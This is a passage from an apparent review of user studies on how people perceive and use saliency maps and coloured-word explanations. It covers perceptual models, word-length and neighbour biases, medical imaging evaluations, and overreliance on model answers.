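From the individual choices, Zhao and colleagues built a perceptual model for each type of display. It estimates the probability $P$ that a person accepts a version of a map:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{IoU} + \beta_2\,\text{entropy} + \gamma_{\text{setting, fit}} + u_{\text{person, setting}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a separate adjustment for each combination of setting and type of fit, and $u$ allows people to differ in the settings they like. The model treats neighbouring settings as similar, because someone who accepts a threshold of 0.4 will probably accept 0.5 too.

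The value of $\beta_1$ was 3.99 for masks and 6.06 for contours. Suppose 40 per cent of people would accept a version of a map. If its IoU were 0.1 higher and everything else stayed the same, the model would predict that 50 per cent would accept it if it were a mask and 55 per cent if it were drawn with contours.

The best setting depended on the type of fit. For masks and contours, acceptance peaked at a low setting for underestimating maps, a higher one for partially aligned maps and the highest for overestimating maps. For heat maps, the lower cut-off mattered most. People responded similarly to heat maps with the full range from 0 to 1 and to those with a narrower range centred on about the same value, which gives some support to the common use of the full range.

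Zhao and colleagues built the model into a prototype tool for designers. As the designer moves a slider to change the setting, a bar chart shows how likely people are to accept each setting. For a map that covered both a microphone and the hand holding it, the tool predicted that people would reject every contour setting.

The tool could also help someone hide a problem. If a classifier relies on the road to recognise a car, a high threshold may remove the road from the map and leave a region that fits the car closely. The model would then predict more agreement, but viewers would learn less about the classifier. Zhao and colleagues say the model doesn't identify a best setting and leave that judgement to the designer. They also suggest using it to replace automatic alignment scores. This would bring the scores closer to human judgement, but they still wouldn't test faithfulness. The model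 needs an outline of the object to calculate IoU and the type of fit, so a person or program must draw one before it can make predictions for a new photo.

### Finer-grained maps and other questions for viewers

Zhao and colleagues used only Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse, and most of their participants probably knew little about AI. Zhao and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers may judge maps differently because they have expectations about how models behave. The participants also answered a question about fit, so their choices don't show what they thought the classifier had used. Someone could agree that a map captures a sheep and still believe that the classifier relied on the grass.

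Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, extended the comparison to finer-grained maps and asked participants about the model. The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. Each saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. In each of 12 trials, they looked at three photos of one class with their maps, estimated how often a ResNet50 classifier got that class right, and predicted which of six other photos it would classify correctly.

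| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 | 40% |

Grad-CAM did best, although its lead over guided backpropagation in the predictions was not significant. All three groups predicted only somewhat better than chance. They trusted the maps about equally and were about equally satisfied with them, so asking people which maps they liked would not have revealed the difference.

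The way the maps were displayed may explain part of Grad-CAM's advantage. Kares and colleagues followed common practice and laid the Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photo. The photo was faint behind the LIME maps and absent from the guided backpropagation maps, though every participant could see the original just above. A fair comparison would have used the same overlay for all three methods.

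Kares and colleagues also measured the share of each map's total score that fell inside a box around the object. With Grad-CAM, an increase of ten percentage points in this share was associated with estimates about 1.4 points more accurate, and the result for guided backpropagation was similar. So fit is somewhat related to how well people judge a model. But the trials covered only 12 classes, and people may have assumed that a map that fit the object meant a correct answer, which would work if the classifier was usually right on those classes.

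Their results do not support a general preference for minimal maps. Guided backpropagation gave the most concentrated maps, measured by how the total score is spread over the pixels, but Grad-CAM was more useful. People who saw guided backpropagation maps made better estimates when the maps were more concentrated, while those who saw Grad-CAM maps did better when they were less concentrated. A second measure, sparseness, seems to contradict this ranking, because Kares and colleagues count low values as concise and Grad-CAM had the lowest. But they may have the direction reversed, since guided backpropagation had the highest value, as one would expect if higher values mean sparser maps.

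*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) reports a small evaluation of displays for a model that answers questions about documents. Ten participants preferred a coloured heat map to a mask for showing which parts of the page were relevant to the question. For showing where the answer was, eleven preferred a simple rectangle and five a mask that darkened the rest of the page. These preferences fit Zhao and colleagues' less favourable results for masks, but the evaluation did not measure how well people understood the displays.

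Researchers can also study perception by hiding a map's label and asking people what the map refers to. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants saw maps for photos containing at least two objects and had to identify each map's target. This question has a correct answer, so researchers can count mistakes. But the question doesn't test whether people know which features the model relied on, because a viewer can recognise that a map is for "sheep" without knowing whether the head or the legs mattered.

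Eye-tracking could show which parts of a display people look at before they decide. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) instead uses it to compare where people look in a picture with the model's saliency map, taking the human gaze as the reference. This tests whether the model and the people attend to similar places, but doesn't show how people read the map.

Differences in how people judge a display may also have little effect on how well they perform with it. Müller found in her review that factors related to the explanation affected people's performance surprisingly little, while the AI system's accuracy affected it strongly.

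## Experiments on coloured words in text explanations

Schuff and colleagues used sentences instead of photos and asked people what they thought the model had relied on, whereas Zhao and colleagues asked whether a map fitted an object. A sentence has only a few words and each has a single score, so a participant can say how important one word seems to have been to the model. Comparing the answers with the words' colours measures the gap between displayed and perceived importance. Unlike the calibration tests on bird photos, this comparison doesn't involve the model's output.

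### 7,500 ratings of single words

Fifty people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the same 150 short sentences from online reviews. Each word had a red background, and a stronger red meant a higher importance score. The colours supposedly explained how a model had judged whether a review was positive or negative. Participants rated how important they thought one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

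Schuff and colleagues assigned the scores at random, with different scores for each participant, instead of taking them from a model. A real saliency method would often give "horrible" a high score in a review, so if people rated the word as important, the reason could be its colour or its meaning. With random scores, long and short words get the same mix of colours on average, as do emotional and neutral ones. Random scores also cover the whole range from white to red evenly. Some of the maps made no sense, but the researchers accepted this because a real model's reasoning may not make sense to people either.

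The experiment tests whether people give two words with the same colour the same rating, whatever the words are, as they should if they read only the colours. No single rating is right or wrong, since nothing determines whether a half-saturated word should get a 3 or a 4.

### Separating colour from everything else

To find out what influenced the ratings, Schuff and colleagues used an ordinal generalised additive mixed model. It assumes that behind each rating lies an impression of importance on a continuous scale, made up of separate contributions:

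$$\text{impression} = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + u_{\text{person}} + u_{\text{sentence}}$$

The model is "additive" because it adds up the contributions. Each $f$ is a smooth curve fitted to the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. A penalty on complicated curves flattens a curve almost to zero if its factor explains nothing. The model also includes terms for pairs of factors, in case word length matters more for some colours than for others.

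"Mixed" refers to the $u$ terms, which allow for some people giving higher ratings throughout and some sentences receiving higher ratings. The model also lets colour affect some people's ratings more than others'. Participants clearly differed both in their overall rating level and in how much colour affected their ratings.

The model is ordinal, meaning that it converts the impression into a rating using estimated cut points. In the first study, an impression between 1.31 and 3.29 gave a rating of 3, and one between 3.29 and 5.15 gave a 4. Because the cut points are estimated, the step from 3 to 4 can differ in size from the step from 6 to 7.

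If viewers took only the colour into account, every curve except $f_1$ would be flat.

### What changed the ratings besides colour

Colour had by far the largest effect, so people broadly understood the maps, but several other properties affected the ratings too. Schuff and colleagues then repeated the experiment in German, with 25 people, 3,750 ratings and a supposed fact-checking model. A further study, with 60 people and 150 other review sentences, used integrated gradients to compute the scores from a real sentiment classifier.

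| Factor | Effect in the first study | German study | Integrated gradients study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Ratings rose up to about eight letters, then fell | Found, but levelled off at about 15 letters | Found |
| Sentence length | Words in longer sentences got lower ratings | Found | Not found |
| Sentiment | Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings | Not tested | Not found |
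| Saliency rank | A word got a lower rating if other words in the sentence had stronger colours | Not found | Found |
| Repeated exposure | Ratings rose over the 150 sentences | Found, but levelled off about halfway | Not found |

Schuff and colleagues show the size of these effects as curves rather than single numbers, and each curve spans a much smaller range than the one for colour. The "not found" results in the last column are weak evidence that an effect was absent, because participants saw ordinary colours for only a third of the sentences (3,000 ratings). The result for sentiment narrowly missed significance.

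The effects of saliency rank and sentence length suggest that people compare the colours in a sentence with one another instead of judging each against a fixed scale. One participant saw four shades in a sentence, thought the word in question had the third darkest, and gave it a 3. Longer sentences usually contain a wider range of colours, so any one word is less likely to look like the strongest. Some participants also treated very pale words as if they had no colour.

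In the German study, capital letters also affected ratings. A word entirely in capitals was rated about one point higher than a lower-case word of the same colour, although this estimate is very uncertain. A capital first letter added about a quarter of a point. The word's position and grammatical role also had significant effects, with higher ratings for expressions of time and for numbers. Schuff and colleagues suggest that such words seem especially relevant to checking facts.

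### Why a longer word can look more important

Suppose "bus" and "timetable" both have a score of 0.5, and so the same shade of red. Schuff and colleagues used a font in which every letter has the same width, so the red box behind "timetable" is three times as wide as the one behind "bus". Someone who judges by the total amount of red would compare 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 with 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and conclude that "timetable" mattered three times as much.

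The area of the coloured boxes could even reverse the apparent order of importance. If "timetable" scored 0.3 and "bus" scored 0.6, the amounts of red (score times number of letters) would be 2.7 and 1.8, so the less important word would have more red. In a photo, a larger bright area has often contributed more, because every pixel in it has its own score, but a word has one score however long it is, so the width of its box doesn't indicate its importance.

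Area can't be the whole explanation, because ratings in the first study fell again for words longer than about eight letters, a fall that Schuff and colleagues only partly explain. The effect of length also depended on the colour, how common the word was and how many sentences the participant had already seen.

### Correcting the colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the distortions. Colour correction uses the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people will overrate or underrate, and changes their colours to compensate. It compares each word with a reference word, chosen so that its predicted importance is about average. The predicted bias is

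$$b = u(s_{\text{new}}, x) - u(s_{\text{old}}, x_{\text{ref}})$$

where $u$ is the predicted impression, $s_{\text{old}}$ is the word's original score, $s_{\text{new}}$ is its current corrected score, $x$ stands for the properties of the word and its sentence, and $x_{\text{ref}}$ stands for those of the reference word. The program works as follows:

1. It predicts how important the word will look with its current colour, averaged over all the participants and sentences in the first study.
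2. It predicts how important the original colour would have looked on the reference word.
3. If the word looks too important, so that $b$ is positive, the program makes its colour slightly weaker. If $b$ is negative, it makes the colour slightly stronger.
4. It moves on to the next word. Since a change to one colour can alter the rank of the others, it goes through the whole sentence many times, in smaller and smaller steps.

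For the sentence "many thanks 2scompany ...", a hundred rounds of the procedure made "thanks" paler and the other words and the dots redder. In most of Schuff and colleagues' examples, the procedure removed more than 80 per cent of the bias. But that figure is the statistical model's prediction, so only new ratings could show whether people saw the words differently.

The reference word is also odd. The researchers tried 10,001 random combinations of properties and chose the one with the median prediction, a strongly negative word of about 25 letters in a four-word sentence. They argue that the reference only has to be neutral, not realistic. But they had fitted the statistical model to words of fewer than 20 letters, so the target for every correction depends on a prediction outside the range of the data.

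### Replacing the colours with bars

The other remedy shows each score as a bar in a separate area next to the sentence. All the bars have the same width, so "bus" and "timetable" get identical bars if their scores are equal. The bottom and top of the area stand for 0 and 1, which gives viewers the fixed scale that the colours lack.

In the integrated gradients study, each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars. The table shows which factors significantly affected the ratings with each display.

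| Factor | Ordinary colours | Corrected colours | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeated exposure | No | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | No | Yes | No |
| Sentiment | No | Yes | No |
| Saliency rank | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bars almost completely removed the effect of word length. This is good evidence that coloured area caused at least part of that effect, since the sentences and scores were of the same kind. Saliency rank still had an effect, which surprised Schuff and colleagues, who had expected the fixed scale to help. With bars, participants also seemed to overrate words at first and lower their ratings over time.

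The case for colour correction is weaker. Schuff and colleagues report that it removed the effect of repeated exposure, and the curve for corrected colours is flat. But the effect was not significant with ordinary colours in this study either, so there may have been little to remove. Word length still distorted the ratings, though in a different way, and sentence length and sentiment had significant effects that they didn't have with ordinary colours.

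A likely reason is that the correction came from a study with random scores. If sentence length and sentiment influenced ratings less in the new study, adjusting the colours for them would have added distortion instead of removing it. Corrected colours also raised ratings overall by roughly 0.7 points on the seven-point scale, while bars lowered them by about 0.4 points. Neither shift is an error in itself, because there is no correct average rating.

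However, readers may not want bars. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) had five medical experts sort 1,000 research articles by type of study with the help of a language model. The interface showed the model's attention weight for each word as background colour, as the darkness of the text or as a bar under the word. The experts found none of these especially helpful, and rated bars lowest. For systematic reviews, they gave bars 1.75 out of 5 for helpfulness and background colour 2.58. Bars also caused the most frustration, scoring 49.4 compared with 30.3 for background colour.

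Carvallo and colleagues didn't ask how important the words looked, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that bars remove the effect of word length. A display can be accurate and still tiresome to read across a whole abstract. This trade-off fits *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026), which describes highlights as cues that draw attention to particular phrases, and bars as a way to show amounts accurately if they have reference points. Highlights help readers find the important words quickly, while bars let them compare the scores.

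### The influence of neighbouring words

The statistical model in these studies treated each word separately, apart from its rank in the sentence. But people read "New York" as one name. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems.

Participants saw 150 sentences from Wikipedia, which has many names and fixed expressions, and were told that a model had decided whether each sentence was a fact. They again rated one word per sentence from 1 to 7. The analysis included 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw scores computed for a real language model with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values.

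The researchers added the scores of each word's left and right neighbours to the statistical model. They counted two words as a phrase if the words belonged to the same small grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often, as "ice" and "hockey" do. In "headquartered in New York since", "York" has a left neighbour from the same phrase, "New", and an unrelated right neighbour, "since".

A strongly coloured word can change how important people rate the word next to it, even when that word's own colour stays the same. In an assimilation effect, a strongly coloured "New" makes "York" seem more important. In a contrast effect, a strongly coloured "since" makes "York" seem less important.

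| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Assimilation for moderately coloured words | No significant effect |
| Left, unrelated | Contrast | No significant effect |
| Right, same phrase | No significant effect | Assimilation for weakly coloured words, contrast for moderately coloured ones |
| Right, unrelated | Contrast | No significant effect |

Jacovi and colleagues explain the results for random scores with an idea from psychology. People tend to judge the parts of a thing as similar when they take it in as a whole, and to notice differences when they look at details. Readers may be more inclined to take in a familiar phrase as a whole and to compare words that are unrelated.

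In both experiments, neighbours mattered and both direction and phrases made a difference, but the neighbours that mattered were not the same. With SHAP scores, only one kind of neighbour had a significant effect, and it was the only kind that had no significant effect with random scores. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is because SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other, while random scores do not. The SHAP experiment also had far fewer participants. It is therefore too early to build a correction for neighbours into a display.

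Both experiments also confirmed the effects of word length and repeated exposure, and neither found an effect of sentence length. The paper reports that both confirmed the effect of capital letters, but its statistics show no significant effect with SHAP scores. Word length is the most reliable of these distortions, appearing in all five experiments with ordinary colours.

Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should keep showing importance word by word. An alternative is to give a whole phrase one colour, but this requires a single score for the phrase. If "New" scored 0.9 and "York" 0.1, an average of 0.5 would not show that the model relied almost entirely on one word. Adding the scores would favour long phrases. It would be better to hide the whole phrase from the model and measure how the output changes. Jacovi and colleagues did not test whether people read coloured phrases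 more accurately.

There is some evidence that people like coloured text. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), users saw several designs for showing how factual the parts of a language model's answer were, and most preferred the one that coloured every phrase. The researchers wrote the answer and its scores by hand and measured only preference, so the result doesn't show that coloured phrases reduce misreading.

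### Seeing and believing

Word length probably affects ratings because of how people see the display, but sentiment may affect them because of what people already believe. A reader who considers "wonderful" important in a review may rate it highly even if its background is pale. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people replace the hard question of what mattered to the model with the easier one of what would matter to them. They call the result belief bias.

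One participant saw the colour correctly but chose not to follow it. They gave a full stop with a red background only a 3, explaining in a comment that they weren't sure why it would be important even though the AI had coloured it.

Bars can keep a long word from getting more ink, but people may still doubt that a model would use punctuation. Schuff and colleagues expect this belief bias to vary more from person to person, so a correction would have to adapt to each user.

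Some effects could come from either a word's appearance or its meaning. Capital letters stand out visually, but in German they also mark nouns, which people may consider more informative. Longer words also tend to carry more meaning than short ones, although the statistical model accounts for word frequency. Researchers could separate these causes by colouring meaningless strings of letters. An effect of length should then remain if it is visual, while an effect of sentiment should disappear. They could also print the same word in a wider font, which changes the coloured area but not the word's meaning.

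People also form wrong beliefs about models from text itself. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people took a test of how well they understood a model's process from its written reasoning. Their scores clustered around the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the best was 48 per cent. Education, a technical background and frequent use of AI made no difference. The paper attributes the errors to a mismatch between the stories people construct and what the model computes, and changing the colours of the words would not correct that mismatch.

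### Do ratings capture what people perceive?

A participant's rating of a word depends on how they perceived its colour, what they then believed about the model, and how they expressed that belief as a number. Without the comment, the participant who gave the red full stop a 3 would seem to have misperceived its colour.

How people choose a rating may also explain the effect of repeated exposure. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people gave cautious ratings at first, to leave room for more extreme cases, and adjusted their ratings once they knew the range of colours. If so, the words looked the same throughout and only people's use of the scale changed. A few practice sentences might then work as well as a colour correction. The researchers left out a practice phase because they wanted to observe such changes.

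A test of perception alone would not mention the model. Participants could adjust a patch of colour until it matched the background of a word, or say which of two words had the stronger red. If they still saw "timetable" as redder than "bus", the distortion would be visual. If they saw the two as equally red, they would be seeing the colours correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion from the larger box. However, this test would miss the beliefs that affect how people use real maps, and perceptual correspondence concerns the importance people infer as well as the colour they see. Ideally, researchers would ask about both colour and importance for the same words.

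Ratings can also fail to predict what people do. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw each word on a red background, which was darker the more uncertain the model had been about that word. Saliency maps use the same kind of display, but their colours show the importance of the input instead of uncertainty about the output.

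Participants who saw the red marks agreed with the model 73.0 per cent of the time, compared with 67.4 per cent for those who saw plain text, although one would expect the marks to make people more careful. They were no more accurate. Both groups reported almost the same confidence in the model's answers, at 3.62 and 3.58 out of 5, so someone looking only at these ratings would have concluded that the colours had no effect. Villavicencio and colleagues don't establish why agreement rose. Language models are often overconfident, so readers may have taken large stretches of pale text as a sign that the answer was sound.

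### Highlights that make wrong answers convincing

Other highlights in language models' answers let readers trace facts back to the question. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) instructed models to put tags around the key facts in a question and the matching facts in their answers. An interface then coloured the tagged passages.

The colours cut the average time people took to check an answer from 62 to 47 seconds and helped them recognise correct answers. But when an answer was wrong, the highlights tended to convince people that it was right. The models chose the highlights themselves while writing, so the colours did not measure what had influenced the answer. An answer can repeat every fact in the question correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, and the matching colours would look just as reassuring.

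## What saliency maps do to people's decisions

A doctor who consults a saliency map can go wrong in two ways. The doctor may believe a false map, such as one that marks a patch of lung that had no influence on the model. Or the doctor may overlook a problem that an accurate map shows, such as the model basing its diagnosis on a label at the edge of the X-ray. A better saliency method or rendering could reduce the first error, and a clearer display or better training could reduce the second. Many experiments record only whether people's final answers improved, so their results can't show which error occurred.

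### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, which is mainly about glaucoma, describes two tests of saliency maps on chest X-rays. In one, Grad-CAM did best of seven saliency methods, but none did as well as radiologists.

The researchers tested ten findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and their outlines served as the correct answer. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. A program turned each map into a region and measured its overlap (IoU) with the correct outline. It also checked whether the map's highest point fell inside the outline, as in the pointing game. The main comparison left out X-rays on which the classifier had missed the finding, so that a wrong diagnosis did not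 count against the map.

| Measure | Grad-CAM compared with the three radiologists, all findings | 95% confidence interval | Lung lesions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU | 24.0% worse | 18.2–29.6% | 76.2% worse |
| Hit rate | 29.4% worse | 23.1–35.5% | 65.9% worse |

These averages combine very different results for individual findings. On IoU, Grad-CAM was significantly worse than the radiologists for five findings but significantly better for collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). On hit rate, it was significantly worse for seven and better for none.

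The mismatch was large for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the classifier would score the first higher about 97 per cent of the time. Yet the map's highest point fell on the device in only 35.5 per cent of cases, and the mean IoU was 0.163. A doctor who used the map to find the device would often look in the wrong place, even when the classifier was right.

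Grad-CAM did worst on small, elongated or irregular findings, as one would expect from a method that enlarges a coarse grid. When an X-ray showed several separate abnormalities, the map often merged them into one large area.

The maps overlapped the outlines somewhat better when the classifier was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.29 across all findings. The researchers suggest that maps may be safer to use after a confident positive answer. But this analysis also included X-rays without the finding, which had no correct region to overlap, so the correlation may arise partly because confident answers were more often right.

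This test can show that a map is a poor guide to where an abnormality is, but not that the map misrepresents what the classifier relied on, which may have been something outside the outline. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell whether the classifier or the saliency method was at fault. No doctor used the maps to make a diagnosis, so the test also can't show that doctors miss warnings.

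The other test, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), applied eight saliency methods to X-rays of pneumonia and of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). Every method failed at least one of the paper's criteria, and all located abnormalities less well than networks trained to locate them. Most were also less repeatable and reproducible than those networks, as their maps changed more when the researchers retrained the classifier or used a different design.

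Such changes matter to a doctor who sees only one map. The radiologist interviewed by Boggust and colleagues had a similar worry about saliency methods that give a different map on each run. A single map could skew a diagnosis that depends on a very small area, but comparing several might take too long.

Arun and colleagues recommend using a detection or segmentation network to locate abnormalities. Saliency maps weren't designed for that task. However, a detection network's outline doesn't explain a separate classifier's diagnosis.

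*MedicalPatchNet*, a later X-ray classifier designed so that its decisions can be explained patch by patch, was also tested on localisation, using the outlines and hit rate from the comparison of seven methods. It classified the ten findings almost as well as a standard network (0.907 compared with 0.908 on the measure that gave 0.97 for support devices), so a more transparent design need not be much less accurate.

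Tests with doctors are much rarer. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a recent systematic review, found 14 studies of explanations for models that read breast scans. Five only judged whether the explanations looked plausible. Seven measured the explanations on the researchers' own data, and two used outside data. None tested whether an explanation changed a reader's decision or workflow.

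### Doctors and other experts

In most of the experiments with experts in Müller's 2024 review, saliency maps didn't improve the experts' decisions. Medical experts usually did no better with maps than with no explanation, though only six of the review's 68 user studies used medical images. Maps also didn't help sonar experts identify mines more accurately.

According to Müller, an experiment by Sayres and colleagues (2019) found that saliency maps made doctors' diagnoses more accurate when the disease was present, but also led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images.

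Normalisation could produce this pattern, because a doctor may take the brightest spot on a healthy image for a sign of disease, however low its original score. But the experiment compared diagnoses with and without maps, so it can't show whether this happened. The model may also have relied on the marked area and been wrong, in which case the map was accurate but the doctors didn't recognise it as a sign of the model's error.

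A map may also lead people to miss important features that it leaves unmarked. Müller cites a study of chess players by Puri and colleagues (2019) as evidence of this. A doctor could similarly overlook a fracture that a map leaves dark because of its black baseline.

In another medical study (Jungmann et al., 2023), maps alone did not improve doctors' diagnoses, but maps shown with the model's prediction and confidence score did. Because the doctors saw all three together, the maps may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

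### How often maps helped

Müller found 47 studies that compared people's performance with and without a saliency map. A study could report several outcomes, such as a benefit in one condition and harm in another, so the shares of studies reporting each outcome add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Outcome | Studies that reported it | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| The map helped | 26 | 55.3% |
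| The map made no difference | 33 | 70.2% |
| The map did harm | 14 | 29.8% |

These figures don't give the chance that a map will help, because a large benefit throughout a study counts the same as a small one in a single condition. Müller searched the literature in February 2024 and included studies regardless of quality. Only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests. Most participants were laypeople, and most of the models used older convolutional architectures.

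The task mattered more than the saliency method. The main patterns in the review were:

| Task | Usual result with saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Noticing that a model relies on a bias | Helpful, with the most consistent evidence |
| Learning how a model tells similar classes apart | Helpful |
| Understanding why a model confuses similar classes | Not helpful |
| Classifying everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
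| Classifying difficult or specialist images | Usually no benefit |
| Learning to classify similar species, with maps as feedback | Helpful |

Müller's explanation for this pattern is that a map shows which parts of an image the model relied on, but not which features of those parts it used. If a classifier recognises wolves by snow, the location alone reveals the problem. But if it confuses two kinds of fox because of their ears, a bright patch on the ears doesn't show whether the model responded to their size, shape or colour.

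The effect also depended on whether the model was right. Maps mostly helped people judge the model when its answer was wrong, but helped them classify the image themselves only when its answer was right. So a map that helps a developer look for errors can be dangerous for a doctor who needs a diagnosis.

### Agreeing with the model too often

Several experiments found that saliency maps made people more likely to accept a model's answer without making them more accurate. When a map marks an informative part of the image, people tend to infer that the model is correct. Agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 patients, and there are only two possible diagnoses, so a doctor who rejects a wrong answer gets the diagnosis right.

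| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the doctor accepts | 70 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong answers the doctor accepts | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Total agreement with the model | 80% | 90% |
| Doctor's accuracy | 80% | 78% |

The doctor gets four more diagnoses right by accepting more of the model's correct answers, but six more wrong by accepting more of its incorrect ones. If a study measured only agreement or trust, the maps would look successful.

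Saliency maps may also change people's minds in the wrong cases. In an experiment by Cau and colleagues (2023), the maps made people agree more with predictions the model was unsure about and less with predictions it was confident about. In another experiment, the maps made laypeople less accurate at classifying highly similar animals in images chosen to fool the model. Müller suspects that people who didn't know the animals followed the model's answer because the map seemed to support it.

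Clearer maps may make people more likely to accept wrong predictions. Biessmann and Refiano (2019) suggested that explanations that are easy to use can be more likely to lead people to repeat the model's mistakes. Maehigashi and colleagues (2023) found that well-placed, interpretable maps could lead people to accept both correct and incorrect predictions. A map that highlights an animal's face looks like good evidence for either of two similar breeds, so even an accurate map may not help people choose between them.

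### Missing the warning

Developers can also misinterpret the maps they use to find faults in their own models. In a study by Balayn and colleagues (2022), people tended to assume that the features marked in correctly classified images were relevant and those marked in misclassified images were not. But a model can classify an image correctly for a bad reason. If it recognises cows by the grass around them, the grass is just as important in the photos it gets right as in those it gets wrong.

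Some developers stopped looking for faults once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples. A map of one image can't show how common the problem is in the rest of the data.

Kim and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps let people tell if a model had used the content of an image or a caption printed on it. In some cases, the maps did not. Researchers can check the answer by removing the captions, so they can establish that people drew the wrong conclusion. Finding out why also requires checking whether each map was accurate.

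Adebayo and colleagues, who devised the randomisation tests, later asked people whether they would recommend a model for sale. The maps made people less likely to recommend a biased model and more likely to recommend a normal one, though participants did not reject the biased model completely. The maps helped when the model relied on a spurious feature, but not when the fault came from wrong labels in the training data, reset weights or unfamiliar images. In those three cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and judge the model by its predicted labels.

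When people ignore a map, they miss any warning it contains. But some faults leave no clear sign in a map. A model trained on wrongly labelled dogs may base its answer on the dog and still give the wrong breed. We can't conclude from the results for such faults that participants overlooked a warning, because the map may not have contained one.

### Learning to predict a model

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested how well people understood a classifier by asking them to predict its answers on new images. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images and the classifier's answers, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. Each participant saw 15 examples and made 21 predictions in total.

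Hiding the maps during the test matters because a map can reveal the classifier's answer without explaining it. Similarly, the highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system revealed whether its answers were right.

Colin and colleagues measured usefulness by comparing people who had seen maps with people who had not:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ examples with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after } K \text{ examples without maps})}$$

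A single utility score combines the results of the three rounds. A score of 1 means the maps made no difference, and 1.34 means roughly a third more correct predictions.

The researchers recruited 1,150 people online, screened them, and assigned about 30 of those who passed to each condition in each of three tasks. In the first task, the classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused.

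The classifier mislabeled half of the husky and fox examples, so knowing the animal was not enough to predict the classifier's answer. A control group saw maps of the visually conspicuous parts of each photo, computed without using the classifier.

| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (hiding one region after another) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
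| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 82 per cent of the classifier's answers on average for huskies and wolves, compared with 62 per cent for people who had seen no maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes.

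The control maps were certainly false as accounts of the classifier, so they show how false maps can affect people's understanding. Colin and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weak. People with control maps did slightly worse on two tasks but slightly better on the leaf task, and the paper doesn't report these differences as significant. Participants may also have learned to ignore maps that were unrelated to the answers, so a false map that resembled a real one might do more harm.

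The husky task comes closer to testing whether people miss warnings, because the classifier is known to rely on the background. With Grad-CAM, many people evidently noticed this reliance. The plain gradient's maps did not help significantly, which may be because they did not mark the background clearly or because people could not make it out among the speckle.

### Automatic scores and usefulness

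Colin and colleagues also asked whether an automated score could predict which maps would be useful to people. They measured faithfulness with the deletion test and found that it was only weakly related to usefulness, and the relation may even have been negative. Some of the methods that did best on the test were among the least useful.

The results show that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee that people will learn anything from a map, but they don't support the paper's suggestion that concentrating on faithfulness may come at the expense of usefulness. Each task included only six saliency methods, which differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show what would happen if researchers made one method more faithful. The deletion test also has weaknesses.

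No single score for a saliency method could predict the results on both tasks where maps helped, because the plain gradient was among the worst methods for huskies and wolves and among the best for leaves. Müller reports a similar mismatch in other studies, for scores that measure faithfulness and for scores that compare a map with areas people marked. Only 14 of her 68 studies compared automatic scores with human performance.

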